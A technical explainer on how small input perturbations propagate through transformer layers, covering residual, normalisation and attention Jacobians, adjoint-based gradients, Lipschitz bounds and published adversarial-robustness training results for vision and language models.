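Each of the two residual steps in a transformer block replaces the hidden states h with h + f(h), where f is the attention or feed-forward branch, including the normalisation in front of it. If h changes by δ, the result of the step changes by

δ + f(h + δ) − f(h) ≈ δ + Jδ = (I + J)δ

Here I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of the branch, evaluated at the clean hidden states. The residual connection copies the perturbation and the branch adds something to it. After L steps the perturbation is approximately

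(I + J\_L) ⋯ (I + J₂)(I + J₁)δ

For two steps, the product multiplies out to I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁. The perturbation therefore reaches the output along four paths, which pass through neither branch, only the first, only the second, or both in turn. With L steps there are 2ᴸ paths, or about 17 million for a model of 12 blocks. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) groups the paths by the number of branches they pass through. In randomly initialised networks of 48 feed-forward blocks, the short paths, which mostly follow the residual connections, account for most of the Jacobian's magnitude. Scaling the branches down shifts the balance further towards short paths, and the network then behaves more like a collection of shallow networks than a single deep one. These networks were untrained and had no attention, so the balance in a trained transformer may differ.

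### The feed-forward layer and normalisation

The feed-forward layer multiplies a token's normalised vector by a matrix W\_up, applies an activation function such as ReLU to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W\_down. Its Jacobian is

W\_down D W\_up

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of the activation function at each hidden unit. With ReLU the slopes are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so the layer passes on only the part of the perturbation that reaches active units. Smoother activation functions give intermediate slopes.

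Inactive units need not block any direction completely. In a random ReLU network, about half the units are active. Everett shows that the Jacobian can keep its full rank once the hidden layer is at least twice as wide as the token vector. In transformers, the hidden layer is usually about four times as wide.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, and then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. Let z be the normalised vector before the learned scale and shift, d its number of entries, and **1** the vector of ones. The Jacobian is

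(1/s) diag(γ) (I − **11**ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/d)

*KiteNorm* (2026) derives this formula and proves that the matrix in the last brackets is an orthogonal projection, which removes the part of δ along two directions and leaves the rest unchanged. Moving along the first direction adds the same number to every entry, which changes only the mean, and the layer subtracts the mean. Moving along the second stretches the centred vector, which changes only the standard deviation, and the layer divides by the standard deviation.

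The vector (3, 1, −1, −3) has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.24. If its first entry rises by 0.4, (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) of the change shifts the mean and (0.18, 0.06, −0.06, −0.18) stretches the vector. The projection in linearised layer normalisation removes both parts and leaves (0.12, −0.16, −0.04, 0.08). Dividing this by 2.24 gives a predicted output change of (0.054, −0.072, −0.018, 0.036). The true change is (0.049, −0.068, −0.016, 0.035).

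Many recent language models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without subtracting the mean. Its Jacobian removes only the component of a perturbation that lies along the input vector. Both kinds of normalisation add a small constant c to the variance or mean square to avoid dividing by zero. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) keeps this constant in its derivation for layer normalisation. Stretching the vector then has c/(s² + c) times the effect of an equally long change in a direction that the projection keeps, where s² is the variance. With s = 1 and c = 0.00001, the factor is about one in 100,000.

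Losing one or two directions out of several hundred hardly matters, and Everett finds that it contributes almost nothing to the loss of rank with depth. The division by s matters much more, because doubling the size of the hidden state halves the effect of the same δ on the branch. In the usual design, which normalises before each branch, the hidden state of a randomly initialised network grows as the branches add to it, so later branches respond less and less to a perturbation of fixed size.

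The original transformer instead normalised after the residual addition. The factor for a step is then the normalisation's Jacobian multiplied by (I + J), so the step removes both the equal shift of every entry and the stretch from the whole perturbation. When normalisation comes first, both directions survive in the residual connection. Later normalisations still remove the equal shift, but the stretch may affect a later branch because z has changed by then.

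*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) computed the exact Jacobians of components in a trained language model. Attention and feed-forward layers expanded perturbations, while normalisation and residual connections counteracted the expansion.

### The attention Jacobian

Attention is the only part of the model where a change to one token affects another. Let x\_i be the normalised vector of token i. Its query, key and value are q\_i = Qx\_i, k\_i = Kx\_i and v\_i = Vx\_i. The score of token j for token i is κq\_i·k\_j, where κ = 1/√d and d is the number of entries in a query. For each token i, the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, which gives weights p\_ij with Σ\_j p\_ij = 1. The output for token i is the weighted average o\_i = Σ\_j p\_ij v\_j.

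A perturbation can change both the values and the weights in this average. When the scores change, each weight p\_ij changes by p\_ij times the difference between the change in its own score and the weighted average change in all the scores for token i. Substituting this into the average and collecting terms, we find that a small change in the score of token j moves the output by p\_ij(v\_j − o\_i) times that change. The score itself changes if either the key or the query moves. The total change in o\_i is therefore approximately the sum of three terms:

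- **Values:** Σ\_j p\_ij Vδ\_j
- **Keys:** κ Σ\_j p\_ij (v\_j − o\_i)(q\_i·Kδ\_j)
- **Queries:** κ Σ\_j p\_ij (v\_j − o\_i)(k\_j·Qδ\_i)

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) gives the same decomposition. The value term averages the perturbations with the existing weights, as if attention were a fixed linear layer. The key term arises because perturbing a token changes how much attention it receives, and the query term because perturbing token i changes how it distributes its own attention. The key and query terms both contain the factor v\_j − o\_i, since moving weight to token j changes nothing if its value v\_j already equals the average o\_i.

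A model runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own Q, K and V. Each head contributes three terms, which the model multiplies by an output matrix and adds up. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the sums run over j ≤ i and a perturbation never affects an earlier position.

Suppose attention is nearly uniform over n tokens, with every weight close to 1/n. The value term is then roughly the average of the changes Vδ\_j. If only one token changes, averaging divides its effect by n, but if every token changes by the same amount, the average equals that full change. Each token's contribution to the key term is also scaled by 1/n. The query term is not diluted in this way, because a change in q\_i alters all n scores at once. The size of the query term depends on how strongly the keys and values vary together across the tokens.

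The effect of uniform attention also depends on why it is uniform. If the query is zero, all scores are equal and the key term vanishes, but the query term can still be large. If all tokens are identical, every v\_j equals o\_i, and both terms vanish. Castin and colleagues note that in this second case, if V is the identity matrix, the largest singular value of the attention Jacobian is exactly 1 for any input length.

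Now suppose that token i puts almost all its weight on one token m. The output is then close to v\_m, so v\_m − o\_i is close to zero, and so are the weights on the other tokens. The key and query terms therefore vanish, leaving only Vδ\_m. Castin and colleagues prove this for inputs in which every token vector grows by a factor R, provided that one token has the highest score with no ties. The scores grow as R², and the key and query terms are also multiplied by R², but the weights approach 0 and 1 exponentially fast, so these terms still vanish. *Echo* (2026) derives the same suppression of the query term from the covariance matrix in the derivative of the softmax.

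Castin and colleagues call this limit oversimplified, because real attention usually gives sizeable weights to several tokens. A vanishing derivative also does not guarantee robustness, because a perturbation large enough to move attention to a different token can change the output greatly, and the linearised loss does not capture this change.

### Two tokens with one number each

The three terms are easy to compute by hand for two tokens whose vectors are single numbers, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. In this example, Q, K, V and κ all equal 1, and there is no normalisation. Token 1 has scores of 1 for itself and 0 for token 2, which give weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so its output is 0.731.

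Add t to x₁. The value term is 0.731t. The key term is 0.731 × (1 − 0.731) × t = 0.197t, and the query term happens to be the same, because token 1's query and key are equal and token 2's key is zero. To first order, the output of token 1 changes by

(0.731 + 0.197 + 0.197)t = 1.124t

| t | Predicted change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.112 | 0.116 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.626 |

The shift in attention accounts for about a third of the predicted change. The prediction is too low because raising x₁ also increases the weight on x₁, which makes the output more sensitive to further increases.

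Token 2 has a query of zero, so its attention weights stay at 0.5 and 0.5 however x₁ changes. Its output changes by exactly 0.5t, so the linear approximation has no error for this token.

If we change x₂ instead, the terms for token 1 partly cancel. The value term is 0.269t, but a larger x₂ also draws attention away from token 1, whose value is higher. The key term is therefore −0.197t, and the total is only 0.072t. Token 2's own output changes by 0.75t, of which 0.5t comes from its value and 0.25t from its query. The full attention Jacobian, with one row for each output and one column for each input, is

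| | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output of token 1 | 1.124 | 0.072 |
| Output of token 2 | 0.500 | 0.750 |

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) writes the general Jacobian in the same layout, but with a block of numbers for each pair of tokens instead of the single number used here.

In the same example, setting x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 concentrates the attention, so that token 1's attention weight on itself is 0.9999. The key and query terms then fall to about 0.001t each, and the value term is almost exactly t.

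### The backward pass

The forward rule gives the effect of one chosen perturbation. To choose the best perturbation, we need the effect of every possible one on the loss, and the adjoint provides this. The adjoint a at some depth is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states there. By the chain rule, the adjoint before a residual step is

(I + J)ᵀa = a + Jᵀa

where a is the adjoint after the step. We start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden states and apply this rule once per step, from last to first. At the bottom of the stack, the adjoint is the gradient with respect to the embeddings. For an image, multiplying by the transpose of the matrix that embeds the patches gives the gradient with respect to the pixels.

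In the two-token example, suppose the loss is token 1's output from the residual step, so the adjoint after the step is (1, 0). Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian gives (1.124, 0.072), and the residual connection adds (1, 0), so g = (2.124, 0.072). Any small δ changes the loss by about 2.124δ₁ + 0.072δ₂, which can be computed without another pass through the network. Under an L∞ budget of ε, this linear estimate is largest at δ = (ε, ε).

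The inner product of the adjoint with the perturbation is the same at every depth, because a·(I + J)δ equals (I + J)ᵀa·δ. For δ = (t, 0), the forward rule gives (2.124t, 0.5t), whose inner product with (1, 0) is 2.124t, the same as g·δ before the step. We can therefore calculate the predicted rise in the loss from the hidden states at any layer.

For the feed-forward layer, the backward rule multiplies the adjoint by W\_downᵀ, then by the activation slopes, then by W\_upᵀ. For layer normalisation, it multiplies by γ, applies the projection and divides by s. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) gives a simpler rule for layers with frozen normalisation statistics, where normalisation only rescales. A transformer computes these statistics from the current input, so its backward rule must also include the projection.

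For attention, let a\_i be the adjoint at the output of token i, and let b\_ij = a\_i·(v\_j − o\_i), the rate at which the loss rises as token i gives more weight to token j at the expense of all tokens in proportion. The gradient that reaches the input of token j is

Vᵀ Σ\_i p\_ij a\_i + κKᵀ Σ\_i p\_ij b\_ij q\_i + κQᵀ Σ\_i p\_ji b\_ji k\_i

The value and key terms now sum contributions from every token that attends to token j. If many tokens attend to it, its gradient can be much larger than the others, and under a single budget for the whole input, token j then receives most of the perturbation. In a model that generates text, a token's gradient comes only from its own position and later ones.

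One backward pass computes all of g, however many inputs there are. Writing out the Jacobian would take much more compute and memory. For 100 tokens of 768 numbers each, the size used in the language models BERT and GPT-2, the Jacobian of a single attention layer has 5.9 billion entries. Castin and colleagues needed only its largest singular value, so they used power iteration instead of writing out the matrix. The backward pass still needs the hidden states from the forward pass, either stored or recomputed, because every Jacobian depends on them.

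### Infinitely many layers

If each residual step adds only f(h)/L, a network with many layers resembles a process in continuous time, with depth u running from 0 to 1. Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues (2026), in *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers*, work out this limit for attention. Token i follows the differential equation

dx\_i/du = F\_i(x₁, …, x\_n; u)

where F\_i is the output of the attention heads at depth u. In a residual network without attention, each input has its own separate equation. Here attention couples the equations of all the tokens, and we have to solve them together.

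With J\_ij for the derivative of F\_i with respect to x\_j, a small perturbation follows the linearised equation, and the adjoint follows a matching equation backwards from u = 1:

dδ\_i/du = Σ\_j J\_ij δ\_j

da\_j/du = −Σ\_i J\_ijᵀ a\_i

The minus sign in the adjoint equation keeps the total Σ\_i a\_i·δ\_i constant in u, as in the layered network. Barboni and colleagues write the equation in integrated form, where the adjoint at depth u is the gradient of the final loss plus the integral from u to 1 of the transposed attention derivatives, each applied to the adjoint at its own depth. They describe it as the infinite-depth limit of backpropagation. They use the adjoint to compute gradients for the weights, but an attack needs its value at u = 0, which is the gradient with respect to the initial tokens.

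If each of L steps multiplies the perturbation by 1 + 1/L, the total factor is 2.61 for 12 steps and 2.69 for 48, and it approaches e ≈ 2.72 as L grows. This limit requires each branch to shrink as the network gets deeper. Everett notes that many frontier models add their branches at full size, so the equations may describe them poorly. The model of Barboni and colleagues also leaves out feed-forward layers, normalisation and the restriction of attention to earlier tokens. Its main use here is to show that the forward and backward rules do not depend on the number of layers.

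Cipriani, Scagliotti and Wöhrer (2023), in *A minimax optimal control approach for robust neural ODEs*, apply the continuous picture to adversarial training in networks without attention. The attack changes the initial state, and training chooses weights to minimise the final loss under the worst of a finite set of perturbations. Each perturbed input has its own trajectory and adjoint. The optimality conditions on the network weights involve an average over the perturbations, in which only those that reach the highest loss can have a positive coefficient. They tested a method based on this result on a two-dimensional classification problem, which is too small to show how the method would perform on images or text.

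### Reusing the adjoint

In PGD every step computes a new adjoint, because the perturbation has moved and the hidden states have changed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, save most of this work by holding the adjoint fixed for several steps. Their method, YOPO-m-n, splits the network into its first layer f₀ and everything after it:

1. Run the whole network forwards and backwards at x + δ, and save a₁, the adjoint at the output of f₀.
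2. Update δ n times. Each time, compute the gradient of a₁·f₀(x + δ) with respect to δ, take a step and project back into the budget. This uses only the first layer.
3. Repeat from step 1 until there have been m rounds, then update the weights with the sum of the weight gradients from all the rounds.

Zhang and colleagues derive the method from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that any optimal solution of a control problem must satisfy. They treat the layers as moments in time, the weights as one player's controls and the perturbation as an opponent's control. In the resulting conditions, δ appears together with the weights of the first layer only. This agrees with the chain rule, since δ can affect the loss only by changing the output of f₀. But the conditions use the adjoint at the optimal perturbation, which depends on δ through all the later layers, so holding it fixed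 is an approximation. In effect, YOPO linearises the later layers and the loss but keeps the first layer exact.

By their count, YOPO-m-n makes m × n updates to the perturbation for m full forward and backward passes. They trained a 34-layer wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
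| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| PGD-5 | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times faster than PGD-10 at similar accuracy, partly because it trained for only 40 passes through the data, compared with 105 for PGD. Per pass, it was about 2.2 times faster. Part of the reduction in passes may come from the method itself, since YOPO uses the weight gradients from every round while PGD discards all but the last, but the comparison does not isolate this effect. Zhang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and they measured robustness with PGD and one other gradient-based attack, before AutoAttack existed.

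*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gives the first convergence proof for the method. It bounds the average squared gradient of the worst-case loss over N weight updates by the sum of three terms. The first shrinks like 1/√N. The second comes from stopping the search for δ early and shrinks exponentially as m × n grows. The third comes from the outdated adjoint and grows like (n − 1)², so it vanishes when n = 1. More training shrinks only the first term, so the method may settle at some distance from a true stationary point. Because the second term shrinks with n while the third grows, increasing n for a fixed number of full passes improves the bound only up to a point. On MNIST, with m fixed at 5 or 10, robust accuracy after ten passes through the data did fall quickly once n was too large.

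The bound is more useful for explaining this pattern than for predicting numerical values. Its proof assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a loss that curves downwards in δ everywhere within the budget. Even logistic regression violates the second assumption, because its loss curves upwards. The constant for the outdated adjoint also grows exponentially with depth when layers can amplify perturbations. If each layer can double a perturbation, the constant exceeds a trillion for 12 layers.

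In a vision transformer, the natural first layer is the patch embedding, which is linear. The gradient of a₁·f₀(x + δ) is therefore the same at every δ, and all n updates point in the same direction. With sign steps and an L∞ budget, three updates of 2/255 give the same perturbation as one update of 6/255. The inner loop can improve on a single larger step only if f₀ also includes at least the first transformer block. In a model of 12 blocks, three inner updates would then take roughly a quarter of the compute of a full pass.

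Freezing the adjoint ignores how the later layers change as δ moves. Attention weights shift, hidden units switch on or off, and the normalisation scales and the gradient of the loss change too. In the two-token example, the gradient at the clean input is (2.124, 0.072), so following the frozen adjoint raises both x₁ and x₂. With a budget of 0.5, this ends at (1.5, 0.5) and raises the loss by 1.087. But once x₁ has grown, raising x₂ draws attention away from x₁, which lowers the loss by more than the larger value of x₂ raises it. A new backward pass at (1.5, 0.5) therefore gives a derivative of −0.041 for x₂. Following it leads to (1.5, −0.5), where the loss is 1.174 above its clean value.

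## How much can many layers amplify a perturbation?

The adjoint gives the effect of a perturbation on one particular loss. The largest singular value of the network's Jacobian, σ₁, gives the largest factor by which a perturbation can grow between input and output, to first order, whatever the loss. It is also the local Lipschitz constant at the input. For a region around the input, such as an L2 ball of radius ε, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest σ₁ in that region. A global Lipschitz constant would have to hold for every possible input.

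*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) describes the Lipschitz constant L as the worst-case sensitivity of the output to small input changes. It also limits how much the loss can rise. The loss gradient at the input is g = Jᵀr, where r is the loss gradient at the logits, so ‖g‖₂ is at most σ₁‖r‖₂. For the cross-entropy loss, ‖r‖₂ never exceeds √2. Under an L2 budget of ε, the linearised loss can therefore rise by at most √2εσ₁, and the true loss by at most √2εL. The second bound involves no linear approximation, but it is useful only if we can find a reasonably tight upper bound on L.

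### Why multiplying the layers overstates the growth

The product of the layers' largest singular values is always an upper bound on the amplification, but it is usually much too high. For example, if two layers have Jacobians J₁, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5), and J₂, with rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 3), each can triple the length of a vector, so the bound is 9. But J₂ halves the coordinate that J₁ triples and triples the one that J₁ halves, so J₂J₁ multiplies every vector by exactly 1.5. The bound is exact only if J₁ sends its most amplified input in the direction that J₂ amplifies most. If the singular values are the same but those two directions are 45 degrees apart, the largest amplification is 6.53.

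The gap between the upper bound and the actual amplification widens with depth. A residual step I + J amplifies a perturbation by at most 1 + σ₁(J), so if each branch J has norm 1, the bound for 24 steps is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. If every branch instead returns a vector as long as the perturbation but at right angles to it, each step lengthens the perturbation by a factor of √2, and the total amplification is 4,096. A branch that partly opposes the perturbation can shorten it.

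Castin and colleagues note that the known bounds on the Lipschitz constants of feed-forward networks are much larger than the true values, and that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. Power iteration on the Jacobian of the whole network avoids multiplying per-layer bounds, but it gives σ₁ at only one input and doesn't bound it at nearby inputs.

### Why attention has no global constant

A linear layer has the same Jacobian everywhere, so its global constant is simply its largest singular value. Attention has no such constant. In the earlier two-token example, set x₁ = R instead of 1 and keep x₂ = 0. A small change t in x₂ then changes the output of token 2 by

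(0.5 + R²/4)t

The factor rises from 0.75 at R = 1 to 25.5 at R = 10, because the query term, R²/4, grows without limit. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that such quadratic growth rules out a global Lipschitz constant for dot-product attention in general.

In practice, normalisation keeps the tokens entering an attention layer within a fixed distance of zero that depends only on the learned scale and shift. A bound that holds for tokens of norm at most R is therefore enough for the attention layer itself, but the division in the normalisation step needs a separate bound.

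### Three local bounds

Here ‖·‖ is the largest singular value of a matrix, n is the number of tokens, and A = κKᵀQ is the matrix that turns two tokens into a score. The three bounds below are for a single head. A bound for several heads is the sum of the single-head bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix.

Castin and colleagues assume only that every token has length at most R, and prove that

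L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ (‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)^(1/2)

If a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, 4n + 1 becomes n + 1. Either way, the bound grows like √n. This growth arises, for example, when all n tokens attend to the same one. A change to that token then appears in all n outputs, and n equal changes together have √n times the length of one.

They also prove that no bound can grow more slowly than √n at the lengths people use, so the bound is tight in n, though not in R. They estimate that a quantity similar to ‖A‖R² is between about 100 and 1,000 in BERT and GPT-2. With ‖A‖R² = 100, ‖V‖ = 1 and 100 tokens, the upper bound is about 3,500, and their lower bound, evaluated at the same scale, is about 10. Another bound does not depend on n, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²) and would exceed 10⁸⁹ here.

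In attention layers of BERT and a randomly initialised GPT-2, the measured σ₁ grew roughly like n^(1/4) on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news data set. Over that range, n^(1/4) rises by a factor of 2.7 and √n by a factor of 7. Growth did reach √n on inputs constructed to be sensitive, with one token far from a cluster of identical ones, but for the random GPT-2 this took token vectors more than three times as long as those from real text. In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, σ₁ could grow faster than √n on real text, apparently because the normalised token vectors were larger in longer passages.

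Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, bound the constant in a ball of radius ε around a particular input X:

L ≤ n(n + 1)(‖X‖\_F + ε)² (‖V‖‖Q‖‖K‖ + ‖V‖)

For an image of 196 patches, the factor n(n + 1) alone is 38,612. If the tokens have a fixed norm, ‖X‖\_F² also grows in proportion to n, so the bound grows like n³. The bound also fails for very small inputs. At X = 0, attention averages the values and σ₁ equals ‖V‖, but the bound shrinks to zero with ε. Normalised tokens are far from zero.

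Neither formula contains the attention weights. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* brings them in:

σ₁ ≤ ‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ m)

P is the matrix of attention weights. For each token, let p be its row of P; m is the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian diag(p) − ppᵀ over all tokens. The first term accounts for the values and the second for the keys and queries. This bound holds at the input X, and extending it to a ball would require the largest value of the right-hand side over that ball.

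For a token whose two largest attention weights are p₁ and p₂, the norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This norm is 1/n for uniform attention, zero when one token has all the weight, and 0.5 when two tokens have half each. A single token whose attention is split evenly between two others is enough to make m = 0.5. The first term also grows if all tokens concentrate their attention on the same one, because ‖P‖ then rises from 1 to √n.

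For the two-token example at (1, 0), we can compare the bounds with the exact answer.

| | Value |
|---|---|
| True σ₁ | 1.30 |
| *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* | 2.03 |
| Castin and colleagues, with R = 1 | 5.74 |
| Hu and colleagues, with ε near 0 | 12 |

The comparison makes the bound of Castin and colleagues look a little worse than it is, because the bound must hold for every pair of numbers between −1 and 1. At (1, −1), for example, the true value is 1.60.

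The three bounds rank in the same order in a large vision transformer. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* reports that its bound, averaged over heads and layers on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, was well below the other two. This bound can in principle grow faster than √n, because ‖X‖² can grow in proportion to n, but at 196 patches the small values of m more than offset this. The estimate of the softmax norm had a mean relative error of 3.5%, compared with 85% for an earlier formula. But the softmax norm is only one factor in the bound, which still multiplies the norms of X, A and V as if their dominant directions lined up. The product over layers has the same weakness.

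### Training with the bounds as penalties

Minimising a loose bound during training could still be useful if it also lowers the true constant. Hu and colleagues add a term to the loss that sums the squared largest singular values of Q, K and V over heads and layers. They estimate these values with one round of power iteration per training step, which makes ordinary training take about 1.5 times as long.

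Without adversarial training, the penalty raised the accuracy of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, on CIFAR-10 from 31.9% to 52.9% under PGD-2 with a budget of 2/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 9.1% to 10.4%, so most of the apparent gain came from the weakness of the two-step attack. Combined with adversarial training, the penalty raised ViT-B's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.3% to 48.8% on CIFAR-10 but lowered it from 26.1% to 22.8% on CIFAR-100. Some results for smaller models are hard to believe. One model has 31.9% accuracy under PGD-20 but 47.1% under AutoAttack, which should be the stronger attack if the budgets are equal.

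*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* penalises the attention weights instead. For each head, its penalty JaSMin adds to the loss the logarithm of the largest value of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) across tokens. This pushes the largest attention weight to be either small or close to 1. If the value is at most 0.09, for instance, the largest weight must be below 0.1 or above 0.9. A second version favours spreading attention over at least k tokens. It does not work directly in models that generate text, because the first k − 1 tokens have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

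The same study compared both penalties on ViT-B and CIFAR-100, again without adversarial training and with a budget of 2/255:

| Training | Clean | PGD-4 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1% | 27.5% | 2.1% |
| Singular values of Q, K and V | 90.1% | 28.1% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.8% | 32.6% | 3.6% |

JaSMin considerably reduced σ₁ of the whole network after the patch embedding. The singular-value penalty lowered its bound on σ₁ but barely changed the mean σ₁. Neither penalty provides nearly as much robustness as adversarial training. The JaSMin model kept 18.9% accuracy under PGD-4 at 4/255, whereas the adversarially trained ViT-B of Hu and colleagues kept 30.2% against a 20-step attack at 8/255.

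### Bounding every derivative separately

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, bound every entry of the attention Jacobian, because a single number such as σ₁ does not show which inputs affect which outputs. Each entry of their attention sensitivity tensor is an upper limit, over a whole set of inputs, on the size of the derivative of one output number with respect to one input number. They start from an interval for each input number and work out the resulting intervals for queries, keys and values, then for scores, weights and finally derivatives. Under an L∞ budget of ε, an output number can change by at most ε times the sum of its entries in the tensor.

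They also state incorrectly that the largest single entry is a Lipschitz constant when changes are measured in the L∞ norm. The sum of the entries' absolute values is needed. For example, both derivatives of x₁ + x₂ are 1, but raising both inputs by ε raises the output by 2ε.

Training adds the sum of all entries to the loss. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, rose from 10.3% to 85.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 91.9%. An epoch took 4.52 minutes, compared with 4.48 for ordinary training and 45.56 for PGD training on the embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer's accuracy under PGD-2 rose from 22.4% to 48.3%.

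These gains are remarkable for so little computation, but there are reasons to doubt them. The image tests used only FGSM and PGD-2. Their baseline figures exactly match those of Hu and colleagues, although the stated budgets are 8/255 in one paper and 2/255 in the other. For IMDB, an appendix reports 99.8% clean accuracy for a setting with almost the same robust accuracy as the main result. The paper also gives certified radii within which the prediction supposedly cannot change, but their derivation limits only how far the winning logit can fall and doesn't account for a rival logit rising at the same time.

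In one layer of the vision transformer, the penalty cut the sum of the tensor from 833 to 0.04. If this figure is right, the output of that attention layer hardly depends on its input, and the residual connection must carry nearly all the information past it. This would stop the layer from amplifying a perturbation, but it would also leave the layer with little of the attention that defines a transformer.

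### Average growth per layer

Amplification factors multiply, so it is often easier to compare their logarithms. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent of k layers is

λ = (1/k) log σ₁

where σ₁ belongs to the Jacobian of all k layers together. The idea comes from the study of chaotic systems, where the exponent measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. Here the layers take the place of time steps. A positive exponent means that the most sensitive direction grows, and a negative one that every direction shrinks. For the two matrices above, λ is (log 1.5)/2 = 0.20, whereas the product bound would give (log 9)/2 = 1.10. Over 24 steps, an exponent of 0.1 amounts to a factor of 11.

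Earlier experiments had found large exponents near decision boundaries, where the predicted class changes. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, asked when this must happen. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with different centres and the same standard deviation σ. Let r be the signed distance from the boundary midway between the centres, and let α be the distance between the centres divided by σ². A classifier that minimises the cross-entropy loss perfectly has the logit αr. Its probability output is most sensitive at the boundary, where the amplification is α/4, but its logit has the same amplification α everywhere. Training the logit to match labels of −1 and 1 with a squared-error loss gives the same decisions, but the logit becomes tanh(αr/2), whose amplification does peak at the boundary.

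With three classes, the probability output can even be least sensitive at the boundary. Suppose two classes tie with probability a each and the third has probability 1 − 2a. Moving straight away from the boundary raises σ₁ if a is below about 0.379 and lowers it if a is above that value. In both cases, the most amplified direction points straight across the boundary.

Inside the network, the exponent may also include growth that the final layer discards. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden numbers, only one of which affects the logit. At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the largest amplification into the hidden layer is 2.04, but the part that reaches the logit is only 0.42. The second figure matters for an attack because the first-order distance to the boundary is again the margin divided by the length of its gradient, and discarded growth does not shorten that distance.

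They used this distinction to fine-tune a small classifier on two interlocking crescents of points, penalising hidden growth that did not affect the logit. The median first-order distance to the boundary rose from 0.95 to 2.18, with accuracy unchanged at about 97%. They ran no attacks to check these distances. Their results show that a large exponent is neither necessary nor sufficient for a nearby change of class. But all their experiments used tiny networks without attention, and the exact formulas depend on the bell-curve classes, so the results are better read as counterexamples than as a description of transformers.

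### Measuring the gradient at three depths

Computing the gradient of the actual loss at each depth avoids both bounds and exponents. *Where to Defend?* (Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that sends text over a noisy radio channel. A three-layer transformer encoder turns each token into 128 numbers, a channel encoder compresses these to 16 for transmission, and a decoder reconstructs the sentence. An attacker may add a perturbation at the embedding, at the encoder output or after the channel encoder. For each point, the paper computes a damage budget, ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation there. By the dual-norm formula, this is the largest rise in the linearised loss under an L∞ budget of ε.

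They then ran PGD at each point with ε = 0.3 and measured BLEU-1, which scores the word overlap between the original sentence and the reconstruction on a scale from 0 to 1. On speeches from the European Parliament, the undefended model scored about 0.10 under attack at the encoder output, 0.71 at the embedding and 0.96 after the channel encoder. The damage budgets, computed on clean inputs, followed the same order, from largest at the encoder output to smallest after the channel encoder.

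The budget was smaller at the embedding than at the encoder output, so by this measure the three encoder layers damped the harmful part of a perturbation here. However, the same ε need not be an equally large change at every point, because the representations may differ in scale. The point after the channel encoder also has an eighth as many coordinates to perturb.

The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Three points would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the damage budgets come from a single training run, although two other runs gave the same order of measured harm. The attack was also close to the linear prediction by design. Its step size of 1 exceeded the budget of 0.3, so every step pushed each coordinate with a non-zero gradient to one end of its range. In the diagnostic runs the attack started from zero, so its first step was exactly FGSM.

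Adversarial training at one point did not always help at another. Relative to the undefended model under the same conditions, BLEU changed as follows:

| Trained against attacks at | No attack | Attack at embedding | Attack at encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.09 | +0.15 | +0.62 |
| Encoder output | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.54 |

Training at the embedding thus protected the encoder output better than training at the encoder output did, and it reduced performance on clean text less. One plausible reason is that a perturbation at the embedding passes through every later layer, so all of them learn to handle it, whereas training at the encoder output never exposes the encoder's own layers to perturbed inputs. Slim and colleagues leave explanations based on amplification to future work. Training at both points kept most of the gain at the encoder output and avoided much of the loss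 at the embedding. Perturbations after the channel encoder did little damage, and training there gained at most 0.02.

The pattern did not hold when a classifier for positive and negative reviews replaced the decoder. Attacks at the embedding then did almost all the damage, and attacks at the other two points barely changed accuracy. Three of the four defended models collapsed during training and gave every review the same label. The fourth, trained with perturbations after the channel encoder, still worked on clean text. Under embedding attacks, however, it was 5 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the undefended model on one data set and about 31 points less accurate on the other. The most vulnerable depth therefore depends on the task as well as on the layers, and the damage budget's ranking was tested only on reconstruction.

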